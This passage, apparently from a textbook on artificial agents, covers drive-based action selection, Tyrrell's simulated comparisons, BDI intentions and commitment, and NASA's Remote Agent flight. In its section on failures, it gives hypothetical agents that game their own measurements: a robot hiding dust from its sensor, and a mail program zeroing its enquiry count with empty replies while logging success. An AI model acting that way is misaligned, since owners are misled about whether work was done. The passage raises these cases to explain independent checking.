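Learning also lets an agent act before anything has gone wrong. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because the cue alone triggered the warming response. Simulated agents that learned from reductions in drive acquired the same response. A robot that learned this way could be fully charged by the time the dog comes home from its walk.

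The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to learn by trying things. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit either way at each step. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest this could explain how naive animals avoid lethal extremes. But when they ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, the furthest any agent strayed was 61 units. If a battery died at a deviation of 50, at least one of those agents would have been stranded. For a real robot, it seems wiser to build in the response to a nearly empty battery and leave the finer trade-offs to learning.

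### When two drives are nearly equal

The reward formula compares actions, but many older systems compare drives. They calculate the strength of each drive and choose an action that serves only the strongest. This rule is easy to build, but it has a well-known fault that Tyrrell calls dithering. When an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty stands between food and water, it eats a little, which makes thirst the stronger need. It then walks to the water, drinks a little, and walks back, so it spends most of its time walking.

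The cleaning robot can do the same. Suppose its dust pressure is 50 and its battery pressure is 49. One round of cleaning lowers the dust pressure to 46 and raises the battery pressure to 51, so the robot heads for the dock. If charging lowers the battery pressure by 5 points a minute, it falls to 41 after two minutes, and the robot returns to the carpet.

Persistence prevents this by giving some advantage to whatever the agent is already doing. If the robot switches only when the other drive exceeds the current one by more than 20, it cleans for four rounds, until the cleaning pressure is 34 and the battery pressure is 57. It then charges for nine minutes, until the battery pressure falls to 12. This calculation ignores travel and any dust that arrives in the meantime, both of which strengthen the case for a margin. But if the margin were too large, such as 80, the robot would keep vacuuming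 a floor that was already clean and would leave for the dock with only 19 points of charge.

Tyrrell got persistence another way, by letting what the animal perceived add to its drive. His first version calculated thirst from the water deficit alone. The animal dithered, and it walked straight past good water when thirst happened not to be the strongest drive. The second version used

thirst = 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × stimulus),

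where the stimulus rises towards 1 as the animal nears water it can see or remember. At a deficit of 0.4, thirst is 0.38 with no water in sight and 0.76 at the water's edge, so an animal that has arrived tends to stay and drink. The form of the expression matters. Adding deficit and stimulus would make a fully satisfied animal thirsty at the sight of a pond, and multiplying them alone would leave a dying animal with no thirst in a desert. With this change the dithering stopped.

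### Fixed layers

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed the subsumption architecture, which chooses between behaviours without comparing their strengths. The usual design fed all sensor readings into one model of the world, which a single planner used to control the motors. Brooks instead divided the control system into layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and performs one task. The lowest layer avoids objects, the next wanders, the next explores, and the layers above build maps and reason about what the robot finds. All the layers run at once, and a higher layer can suppress the signals of a lower one.

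A cleaning robot on this plan might have a bottom layer that turns away from whatever touches the bumper, a middle layer that wanders with the suction on, and a top layer that steers to the dock when the charge drops below 20 percent. The designer decides which layers override others when wiring them together. The robot reacts quickly because sensor readings don't have to pass through a central planner, and if the docking layer breaks, the robot still cleans and avoids table legs.

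The drawback is that urgency matters only at the thresholds. At a charge of 19, the robot abandons a spilled flowerpot that it could have cleared in a minute. At 21, it leaves the dock again, unless the designer has added a second threshold for leaving, such as 95. A robot with fixed layers can therefore also switch back and forth between tasks. Tyrrell left subsumption out of his comparison of mechanisms because, according to Bryson in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, he thought it too ill-defined to count as a method of action selection.

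### Maes's network, one cycle at a time

In 1989, Pattie Maes proposed a third arrangement, a network with one node for each thing the agent can do. The action emerges from activation that flows between the nodes, rather than from a ranking or a fixed order of layers. As Tyrrell describes it, each node has a level of activation and three lists: the conditions that must hold before it can run, those it tends to make true, and those it tends to make false.

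In this example, a robot vacuum has four conditions, "dock signal detected", "on the dock", "dirt underneath" and "battery full", and three nodes. *Charge* requires being on the dock and fills the battery. *Drive to dock* requires the signal and puts the robot on the dock, but takes it away from the dirt. *Vacuum* requires dirt underneath and cleans the floor. The robot is on the carpet, over dirt and within range of the dock's signal. The numbers below are invented, and the example leaves out Maes's rules for scaling the flows.

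1. Activation enters from outside. Each true condition sends 20 to the nodes that require it, so *drive to dock* and *vacuum* get 20 each. Each goal sends its strength to the nodes that would achieve it directly: 60 from the battery to *charge*, 30 from the floor to *vacuum*. The levels are now 60 for *charge*, 20 for *drive to dock* and 50 for *vacuum*.
2. Activation spreads between nodes. *Charge* can't run yet, so it passes its 60 back to *drive to dock*, which could make it possible. *Drive to dock* can run, so it passes its 20 forward to *charge*, which it would enable. *Vacuum* inhibits *drive to dock*, which would take the dirt away; if such links carry a fifth of the sender's activation, that removes 10. The levels are now 80, 70 and 50.
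3. The network looks for nodes whose conditions all hold and whose activation exceeds a threshold, set here at 60. *Charge* has the most activation but the robot isn't on the dock. *Vacuum* falls short of the threshold. *Drive to dock* qualifies, and the robot sets off.
4. The network resets the node that ran to zero and rescales the others to keep the average constant. If no node had qualified, it would have lowered the threshold by 10 per cent and repeated the cycle.

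The design is attractive because it produces something like planning without a planner. Activation from the battery's need reached *drive to dock* through *charge*, and a longer chain, with a node that searches for the signal, would work the same way. The network can also take opportunities as they arise, because activation comes from the surroundings as well as from the goals.

### Tyrrell's comparison

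Tyrrell built a simulated world to compare these ideas. In it, a small, omnivorous male animal had to deal with many problems at once. It had to find water and three kinds of nutrient, escape predators on the ground and in the air, avoid cliffs and wandering herds, groom itself, get home before dark because it was blind at night, and find and court mates. It often misperceived anything that wasn't right next to it. The score was the number of times it mated before it died, so survival counted only because it allowed more mating.

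To check that no mechanism did well merely because it suited the details of this world, Tyrrell added three variants, which changed the animal's perception, navigation and control of its movements. Each mechanism ran for 6,600 simulated lives across the four versions.

| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Every need rates every relevant action, and the best overall rating decides | 8.31 |
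| Strongest drive | The strongest need decides alone | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | One winner at each level, from general need down to single action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | The highest pressure decides, and pressure builds up over time | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | Activation spreads until one node qualifies | 0.25 |

Individual lives varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 for each of the top three, but with so many lives the averages are accurate to about 0.15. The gap between the second and third rows is smaller than that, so it isn't evidence of a real difference.

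The winning mechanism was Tyrrell's own extension of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton. Its advantage is that every need can affect the final choice. Suppose the cleaning robot is heading for its dock and can take a direct route or a slightly longer one across a dusty rug. Under the strongest-drive rule, only the need to recharge counts, so the robot takes the direct route. If the need for a clean floor also counts, the robot may choose the longer route because it serves both needs. Tyrrell's hierarchical decision structure kept most of the same connections and weights but selected only one need at the top level, and it scored 2.2 points lower.

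The advantage was smaller, though, in the version with altered perception, where the top three nearly tied at 3.61, 3.48 and 3.29. Weighing everything at once may help only when the agent has reasonably good information about all of it.

Lorenz's reservoirs did badly because their pressure depended on the history of a deficit as well as its present size. The deficit controls how fast the pressure rises, and only the right behaviour releases it, so two animals with the same water deficit can have very different urges to drink. Tyrrell capped the pressures, let them drain gradually and froze them overnight, but still could not keep them in step with the deficits. Calculating a drive at each moment from the current value of the quantity it depends on avoids this problem.

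Tyrrell criticised how Maes's network distributes activation. Its goals send activation only to actions that satisfy them directly, such as eating, and these pass it back to preparatory actions, such as approaching food. Tyrrell's animal had three ways of eating, for cereal, fruit and prey, and when none was possible, all three passed activation to "approach food". The network should divide that total by three, because all three served the same hunger. But "explore" received activation from nodes that served hunger, thirst and mating, and dividing that total would be wrong, because exploring helps with all three needs. Nothing in the network distinguishes the two cases, so no single rule for dividing works.

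Tyrrell tried four versions, the last of them a compromise, and many parameter settings, but the animal still tended to set off towards water when it could have eaten the food in front of it. He also found that resetting the winning node to zero works against persistence, and that the sensors register only whether food is present, not how much there is or how near it is. Tyrrell (1994) repeated his criticisms of the network in a journal article and concluded that central parts of its design caused its problems.

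Tyrrell himself called comparisons between the scores fairly weak evidence. He couldn't optimise the parameters automatically, so he gave each mechanism about the same amount of manual tuning, and his own mechanism won in a world he had designed. He also acknowledged that Maes had specified her network more exactly than the others were specified, which left less room to fix its flaws in her favour. Even so, a gap between 0.25 and 6.23 is hard to attribute to tuning, and the flaw in the division rule counts against the network regardless of the scores. The test doesn't establish that the network would fail at a small job, since a cleaning robot with two goals and a handful of nodes would run into the division problem far less often.

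There is also evidence against considering every need until the final choice of action. Bryson tested a mechanism called Edmund in the same simulated world, against Tyrrell's own code for his best mechanism, and reports that Edmund outperformed it. Edmund serves one need at a time, so it never takes compromise actions. On each cycle it checks its drives in order of priority, performs a single short action for the first one that has been triggered, and starts again from the top. Bryson argues that the simpler structure makes a good agent easier to design, which would help anyone who otherwise has to adjust dozens of weights by hand. Her result suggests that how a designer breaks up the problem can matter more than whether the mechanism considers every need at once.

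### A robot, a game and some recent agents

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had drives that only people could satisfy, including a social drive and a drive for stimulation. According to Berto and colleagues, the robot classified each drive as too low, in balance or too high, so the set point was a range. Drives in balance strengthened the robot's positive "emotions" (internal variables that shaped its face and behaviour), and drives out of balance in either direction strengthened the negative ones. When somebody waved a toy too close for too long, stimulation rose above its range and the robot's face showed it. The person usually backed off, which brought stimulation back into range.

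The commercial computer game *Creatures*, first released in 1996, used a similar mechanism. Steve Grand and his colleagues gave each of its small furry animals a neural network that selected an action at every step, and a simulated body chemistry in which drives such as hunger and boredom were chemical levels. When an action lowered a drive, the program released a reward chemical that strengthened the connections behind that action. Players could also reward an animal by stroking it or punish it by slapping it. The animal's agenda therefore came from its drives, but players could influence how it learned to satisfy them.

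Hull's theory doesn't account for people eating chocolate when they aren't hungry. To explore this, Berto and colleagues simulated a mobile robot whose only drive was for energy. Each charging spot gave it a fixed amount of "pleasure" as well as power, and they varied how fast its energy ran down. Pleasure changed the learned behaviour most in robots that used energy slowly and had some to spare. Robots whose survival was at risk learned to ignore the pleasure.

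Research on such agents has picked up again, mostly in simulation. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews Keramati and Gutkin's approach and presents autonomous robots as a future application. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same kind of reward and adds "vulnerability", meaning that as an agent's internal state worsens, the agent becomes less able to repair it. A robot that slows down as its battery empties is vulnerable in this sense, and should start for the dock earlier than the plain distance formula suggests. In one of the paper's conditions, the agents also sense a partner's internal state. Curiosity can serve as a drive too, but *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) separates it from homeostatic rewards, which keep working when there is nothing new to find.

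An agent with several gauges may be unable to read them all well at once, and then it has to choose which to focus on before it selects an action. In the most informative recent experiment on this choice, *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent should concentrate on the gauge for its most urgent need. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two squares of food and two of water. Hunger and thirst worsened at every step, and either could kill it. Its air also ran down while it stood on water, but running out was not fatal. A fourth gauge gave no useful information.

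The agent had a fixed total accuracy to divide among the four gauges. In the plain version, each reading was correct 65 per cent of the time. In the attentive version, the agent estimated which need was most urgent and read that gauge correctly 90 per cent of the time, which reduced accuracy on the other three to about 57 per cent. Over 11 layouts, with 32 runs of 100 trials on each, the attentive agent survived to the end of 41.4 per cent of trials and the plain one 19.9 per cent. A control that concentrated on the least urgent need did worse than the plain agent, so the benefit came from focusing on the most urgent need, not simply from dividing accuracy unevenly. Even an agent given a true model of the world survived only about 66 per cent of the time.

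Most of the benefit seems to have come through planning. When Grimbly and colleagues let the higher accuracy affect the agent's beliefs but not its evaluation of plans, survival fell by 20 percentage points. When they did the reverse, the agent did at least as well as the full version.

The difference of 21.5 percentage points is a safer figure than the doubling, because both averages include many zeros and their ratio depends heavily on the mix of layouts. On the layouts with the most distant resources, every version died every time, because an agent that starts full has about five steps before hunger or thirst kills it and the further resource lay six squares away. The plain agent also never survived on the layouts of medium difficulty.

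Switching attention between drives wasn't always necessary. On the easy layouts, an agent that always favoured hunger survived as often as one that switched, at 83 per cent. Where the more urgent need alternated between food and water, switching raised survival by 23.5 percentage points. The advantage shrank as the world became less predictable. When food squares could turn to poison, survival was 55.7 per cent with switching and 22.2 per cent without it at the lowest rate of change, but 8.4 and 4.3 per cent at the highest. These results come from a tiny grid with hand-written rules for attention, and nobody has yet shown the same gain in a physical robot.

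### How a drive system fails

A robot can end up never acting on a weak drive. The distance formula combines quantities in different units, so the choice of units sets how much each one counts. Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot had measured dust from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. With a full battery and the worst dust the gauge can register, the drive is 10. A round of cleaning removes 2 points of dust and uses 10 of charge, which leaves a drive of √(10² + 8²) = 12.8 and earns a reward of −2.8. A robot that considers only immediate reward will never leave its dock. One that also counts later rewards could learn that recharging after cleaning earns 4.8, and so would clean.

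Starvation shows up in a log as one reading that stays far from its set point while the action that would correct it never appears. It is easy to miss in a short test because a robot on its dock looks as if it has finished its work. Some ethologists expected the problem to be general, and David McFarland suggested that activities such as grooming might never win a plain competition between drives. Tyrrell found that they could win, but only because he had adjusted the formulas until each need won about as often as he wanted. In his tests, a drive could also win too often. In the first version of Lorenz's model, the urge to mate built up for so long that it outranked escaping from predators, until Tyrrell put a ceiling on it.

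Oscillation is easier to spot because the robot keeps crossing the room. The useful measurements are the number of switches per hour and the share of time spent travelling instead of cleaning or charging. Giving the current activity a margin over the others usually helps, but too large a margin causes starvation, so the designer has to watch the neglected drive while increasing the margin. A single drive can also oscillate if its feedback arrives late.

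The failure that matters most to an agent's owner is when the agent satisfies its sensor without meeting the underlying need. Animals do this too. They work for saccharin, although it has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by changing one term in their formula, so that reward depends on how much the animal estimates a food will reduce the drive. Animals can't wait for digestion before they learn, so they estimate from taste and smell, and the taste of saccharin makes the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, although both reduced their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only while the estimate is unbiased.

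The cleaning robot's drive depends on its dirt sensor, so anything that lowers the reading counts as cleaning. The robot could blow dust under the sofa, or learn to spend its time on the kitchen tiles, where the reading is always low. A mail program with a drive to reduce unanswered enquiries could bring the count to zero by sending each client a line that says "Thank you, we will be in touch". In each case the drive reaches its set point and the agent's log records a success. To find out whether the work was done, the owner needs a measurement that the agent doesn't use, such as wiping the living-room floor with a white cloth or telephoning a few of the clients.

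## Programming goals and the commitment to them

A drive pushes an agent to correct a reading, but it doesn't describe a particular situation for the agent to bring about. If the manager of the translation bureau wants to meet a certain publisher, no gauge will lead her mail program to arrange the meeting. The designer can instead write that situation into the program as a goal and leave the program to find the actions that achieve it.

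A written goal can produce behaviour nobody scripted because it leaves the steps open. Suppose a program has a few general rules: a meeting needs a time that both sides accept, proposing free hours is how to get one, and an automatic reply that names a deputy supplies another address to try. Asked to arrange a meeting, the program works backwards from the goal, proposes two free hours, receives an automatic reply and writes to the deputy. Its programmers wrote the rules, but the sequence of steps depended on which message arrived.

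### Goals to reach and goals to maintain

An achievement goal describes a state that the agent should bring about once. Arranging the meeting is an achievement goal, and the program finishes when both sides agree on a time. A maintenance goal describes a state that should continue to hold, such as every enquiry getting an answer within a day, so it has no end point.

A designer has to treat achievement goals and maintenance goals differently. Most agents delete an achievement goal once they have reached it, which keeps them from arranging the same meeting twice. If a mail program applied that rule to its maintenance goal of keeping enquiries answered, it would delete the goal the first time it had no unanswered enquiries and would not answer any that arrived later.

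Some maintained states are easy to restore after they fail. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a NASA program that controlled a spacecraft in 1999. Its executive, the part that carried out plans, treated a goal as a state to maintain for a set period, such as keeping a device switched on. If the executive found the device off during that period, it switched the device back on. The mail program can't undo a missed deadline, so it has to act beforehand, and for that it needs an estimate of how long each answer will take to write.

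### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known design for agents with programmed goals comes from philosophy. In 1987 Michael Bratman argued that intentions have a role in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires together can't fill. He described intentions as partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out. For example, someone who has decided to take the ten o'clock train doesn't keep reconsidering whether to drive.

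*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) turned this idea into a formal logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI). An agent's beliefs are its stored information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires may conflict with one another. Its goals are desires it has chosen, which must be consistent with one another and which it must believe it can achieve. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

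In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff explain why a program needs to store its intentions. When the world changes about as fast as an agent can compute, an agent that follows classical decision theory may spend its time choosing, because it must choose again whenever circumstances change. An ordinary program runs to the end whatever happens, so it may complete a plan that has become useless. An agent that stores its current intention can carry on with it by default and reconsider only occasionally.

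The mail program could go through the cycle like this when the manager asks for a meeting with the publisher:

1. **Update beliefs.** The program reads her request and the calendar, and records that she is free on Thursday at two.
2. **Generate options.** It could propose Thursday, suggest a telephone call, or ask the publisher for suitable times.
3. **Adopt an intention.** It selects a meeting on Thursday at two. From now on it can refuse other requests for that hour without weighing them afresh.
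4. **Select a plan.** Each plan in its library has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. The one it selects consists of proposing the time, entering the meeting in the calendar once the publisher accepts, booking a room and sending the draft contract.
5. **Act.** The publisher accepts, and the program enters the meeting and books the room.
6. **Reconsider.** Before the contract goes out, the publisher cancels because she is travelling until Monday. The program updates its beliefs, finds that the Thursday meeting is no longer possible, and deletes the intention along with the unfinished part of the plan.

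The goal of meeting the publisher remains, so the program starts again with options for the following week. (In Rao and Georgeff's version of the loop, the agent performs at most one basic action per pass, so step 5 would take several passes.) But the room is still booked, because deleting an intention cancels its remaining steps without undoing the completed ones. Unless the designer wrote a plan for cancellations, or a maintenance goal such as "no room without a meeting", the bureau will pay for an empty room.

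Rao and Georgeff admit that the general form of their design is impractical, because working out everything that follows from an agent's beliefs could take unlimited time. Their working systems store only simple facts about the present and choose from plans that people wrote in advance. This makes the agents faster and easier to check, but also less inventive. The mail program can combine its plans in an order nobody foresaw, but it will never suggest a phone call unless one of those plans includes it.

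### When to drop an intention

The program gave up the Thursday meeting because it had become impossible. This is one of three rules that Rao and Georgeff define for when a program gives up an intention. In the table, the program intends to arrange a meeting with the publisher that the manager has asked for.

| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | What the mail program does |
|---|---|---|
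| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | It goes on writing to the publisher even after her firm has closed |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | It stops when the firm closes, but not when the manager loses interest |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals | It also stops when the manager withdraws the request |

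The open-minded rule also covers the case of the closed firm, although it has no explicit condition about possibility. An agent can only have goals it believes it can achieve, so once a goal looks impossible, the agent no longer has it.

All three rules depend on what the agent believes. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The proof relies on an axiom that no intention lasts for ever and on the rule that a blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. It doesn't establish that this belief is true. To prove actual success, they have to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, which they concede is hard for real agents to satisfy. They also point out that the proof doesn't depend on the agent acting on its intentions.

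Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, had also specified commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop its goals. As Rao and Georgeff describe it, a "fanatical" agent gives up a goal only when it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An agent with "relativized" commitment can also give up when some other specified condition holds. The manager might want the meeting only to get a contract signed, so the program could drop the meeting if the signed contract arrives by post, provided somebody has told it why she wanted the meeting.

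An agent can also follow different rules for ends and means. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. This would probably suit the bureau, because the manager could withdraw the request at any time, but the program wouldn't reconsider the choice of Thursday with every new message.

The air-traffic system OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, used single-minded commitment. One of its agents worked out the landing order and an arrival time for each aircraft. It kept to that schedule until it believed all the aircraft had landed in order, or no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its time, the agent didn't recalculate, even though a better order might have existed. Controllers and pilots presumably benefit from a stable schedule.

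### How often to reconsider

Even a single-minded agent has to check whether its intention is still possible, and checking takes time it could use to act. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation to study this trade-off, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points, while objects appear and disappear. The experimenter can adjust the robot and how fast its world changes. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best reasoning strategy to depend largely on the environment.

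Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simpler version, where the agent scored by reaching holes and needed no tiles. They varied how fast the world changed and how long the agent took to plan, and measured its score as a share of the highest possible. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before it reconsidered, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents could do better because they abandoned hopeless plans early and noticed new opportunities.

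A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the next hole is always ten moves away, and reconsidering takes a fifth as long as a move. In the time a move takes, a hole has a 1 per cent chance of vanishing in a slow world and a 10 per cent chance in a fast one. An agent whose hole has vanished sets off for another as soon as it finds out. The table gives the average number of holes each agent reaches in the time 1,000 moves would take.

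| Agent | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Bold: thinks once, then walks all the way | 88 | 33 |
| Cautious: thinks before every move | 78 | 39 |
| Alerted: thinks once, but learns at once if the hole vanishes | 93 | 55 |

In the fast world, about two thirds of the bold agent's walks end at a hole that has already disappeared. The cautious agent does better there only because thinking takes little time. If thinking took as long as a move, the bold agent would win in both worlds, by 29 to 13 in the fast one.

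The alerted agent does best throughout, which supports the compromise that Rao and Georgeff recommend. They assume that an agent can detect potentially significant changes instantly, and conclude that it can then reconsider much less often. A real agent's ability to detect such changes depends on its sensors. The mail program receives a message when a client cancels, but not when a client goes to another bureau without cancelling.

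The effort of reconsidering also varies within one job. The mail program can check the calendar before every step, because this takes a fraction of a second, but it should rarely ask the manager whether she still wants the meeting.

### Remote Agent takes over a spacecraft

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine and the control program Remote Agent. Spacecraft operators usually write detailed sequences of timed commands. With Remote Agent, they stated goals instead, partly because they couldn't know the exact conditions on board. According to Bernard and colleagues, the mission profile contained only two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

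Remote Agent worked out the rest using a model of the spacecraft. From this model, its planner could infer that determining the orbit required photographs of certain asteroids. The planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to use, then scheduled the photographs and added turns to point the camera. The model also specified that the camera couldn't take pictures while the engine was thrusting, and that thrusting required a fixed heading and 2,416 watts of power. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. The executive then broke the plan down into commands, and a third component diagnosed faults.

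Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on Monday 17 May 1999. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report that they became worried when the planner's search soon took a different course from the one they had seen on the ground. The spacecraft's file of asteroids differed from the one used in testing, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. Engineers had also simulated a fault that left the camera's power switch stuck on. Remote Agent couldn't carry out its plan to turn the camera off, so it made a new plan with the camera on.

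At about seven the next morning, the engineers noticed that Remote Agent hadn't shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped. Two of its threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) were each waiting for a signal from the other.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how such an error arises. One thread checks for new events, finds none and prepares to wait. Another thread sends a signal after the check but before the wait begins, so the first thread misses it and keeps waiting. A "critical section" prevents any interruption between the check and the wait, but the programmers had left one out. The error hadn't appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Havelund's group had found the same pattern in another part of the executive in 1997, using software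 that examines every possible order of events in a simplified model of the program.

Neither the goals nor the plan contributed to this fault. The 12-hour limit on thrusting gave no protection because the software that should have turned off the engine had stopped.

The engineers sent Remote Agent low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run, having met about 70 per cent of their objectives. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the cause of the error, and they soon wrote a correction. The managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the error was unlikely to recur within a few hours. They accepted a new six-hour test, which the team designed and tried out overnight in about ten hours and ran on Friday. A lost message left Remote Agent with an incorrect estimate of the engine's state, but this did no harm, and the team met its remaining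 objectives.

Remote Agent showed that a program could turn two brief goals into workable plans on a real spacecraft. It met every objective, but this is limited evidence because the objectives were demonstrations, such as replanning after a failure, and the team had simulated the failures. The program ran for about 20 hours before it stopped and for roughly six more on Friday, which is too short to establish how reliable it was.

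People on the project disagreed about its effect on later missions. Nayak and colleagues believed in 1999 that NASA missions had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the experiment a technological success but a "political disaster" that had failed to open the way for later autonomous missions. He said no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control up to then.

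### When an expectation fails

To detect faults, Remote Agent's diagnostic component predicted the sensor readings that should follow each command. If the actual readings differed, it looked for the failure most likely to explain them and recommended a repair. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan. According to McHale, a journalist who covered the mission for *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, Remote Agent correctly distinguished a faulty device from a faulty sensor in the simulated failures. It also worked around a thruster stuck off by switching to another set of thrusters.

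Throughout, it kept the goals it had received. It could leave out low-priority goals it had no time for, such as photographing some of the asteroids, but it didn't add new ones. An agent with goal-driven autonomy can add new goals. It predicts what it should sense, and when a prediction fails, it looks for an explanation. It then determines whether the explanation calls for a different goal and, if so, whether to pursue that goal now, later or alongside the old one.

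The cleaning robot expects to find less dirt after each pass, but it may detect more if the family's dog has had an accident on the carpet. An agent that only replans might keep making passes and spread the mess through the house. A goal-driven robot might conclude that the dirt is wet and sticking to its wheels. It would then suspend the goal of a clean floor and adopt the goals of staying where it is and alerting the family.

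The simplest way to supply a new goal is for the designer to write rules that link explanations to goals, such as "if the wheels are spreading dirt, stop and call someone". The agent then changes its goals without asking, but only to goals that somebody has approved in advance. Agents can also acquire goals through learning or internal motivation, which gives their owners less control over the result.

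The flight of Deep Space 1 is evidence for only the first half of this process, since Remote Agent noticed discrepancies and explained them well enough to continue. A wrong explanation also matters more when it can change the goal. If the robot mistakes a damp patch from mopping for an accident, it leaves the floor dirty and calls for help all afternoon. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish planning autonomy from goal autonomy, and an owner who is happy to grant the first may well want to limit the second to a short list of goals.

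### What the author of a goal leaves out

People who write a goal leave out whatever they take for granted. For example, a spacecraft could have met the 12-hour limit on its ion engine by never starting it. Remote Agent did start the engine, because the navigation software supplied a thrusting schedule as a further goal.

Remote Agent's original six-day test would have turned the camera off three times. In early March 1999, little more than two months before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 told the team that they didn't want the camera turned off at all, because they were concerned about how this would affect its temperature. Nayak and colleagues then designed a shorter test in which the simulated stuck switch lasted the whole time, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

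A maintenance goal can repair this kind of omission once someone has noticed it. The goal "keep the camera on" would restrict every later plan, including plans made after a fault. The bureau's manager could also require that no quote ever fall below cost, whatever the program's other goals. But she has to think of the condition first, and troublesome conditions tend to be ones that seemed too obvious to write down.

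Reconsideration lets an agent catch plans that have gone out of date, as when the publisher cancelled, and an open-minded agent will also stop when its owner withdraws the goal. But the agent reconsiders by comparing its beliefs with the goals it has. If nobody specified that an empty room shouldn't stay booked, it will find nothing wrong however often it reconsiders.

Rao and Georgeff designed their logic so that an agent can foresee a side effect of its actions without intending it. Their example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but doesn't intend the pain. This is a sensible account of intention, but a patient also dislikes pain and will ask for an anaesthetic. An artificial agent has no reason to avoid a side effect unless the effect conflicts with one of its goals. A mail program might free Thursday afternoon by moving three clients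 to Friday, despite a stored belief that clients resent being moved.

Tests can have the same omission, because the people who write them take similar things for granted. The formal tests of Remote Agent's planner were based on the assumption that spacecraft turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour, which could leave the planner unable to find a plan in time. The team found most of these planning problems outside the formal tests, in the last months before the flight.

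Checking the plan as well as the goal is more direct. Before the flight, the spacecraft's subsystem engineers reviewed the commands Remote Agent had issued in its standard test runs, and software checked them against the flight rules. The manager could do the same for unusual requests by having the program list its intended steps before it starts. She might never think to write a rule about moving other clients, but she would probably object if she saw that step on the list.

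## Letting an agent form its own goals

A list of goals covers only what its author thought of, so some designers let the agent add to it. For example, a translation bureau's mail program might detect that clients ask for certified translations every March and set a goal of having the forms ready in February. The bureau's manager never asked for this and may not have noticed the pattern.

Norman and Long argue in *Alarms* that a fixed set of goals is too rigid for an agent in the real world. Goals can go out of date or recur at intervals that depend on events. A designer may also want an agent to learn skills before anyone has a use for them.

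An owner who grants goal autonomy no longer chooses everything the agent pursues, so she needs to know what does the choosing.

### Rewards, goals and selection

A reward signal and a selection process can also shape what such an agent pursues, and both are easy to mistake for the goals it represents. A reward signal is a number that the agent uses to adjust its behaviour as it learns. A selection process determines which agents, or which versions of a program, survive. For example, a cleaning robot could learn from a reward for each gram of dust it collects without representing a clean floor, and the manufacturer might have kept that version because customers returned it less often.

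Observers can also see goals where the agent has none. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) points out that describing a system as having goals doesn't show that those goals determine its behaviour. The paper's program starts with no notion of goals. It records its actions and the resulting states, then infers a set of conditions that its behaviour could be interpreted as aiming for. At first, this goal only describes the program's behaviour. Botelho and colleagues speak of an agent "adopting" a goal only when the goal also shapes what the agent does.

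Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated reward from selection in a simulation. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole history h, as evolution does with an animal's life. A reward function r supplies the numbers from which the agent learns during that life. The best reward function is the one whose agents score highest on average over the environments they may be born into:

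r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Nothing in this definition requires the reward to resemble the fitness.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a six-by-six grid for 75,000 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

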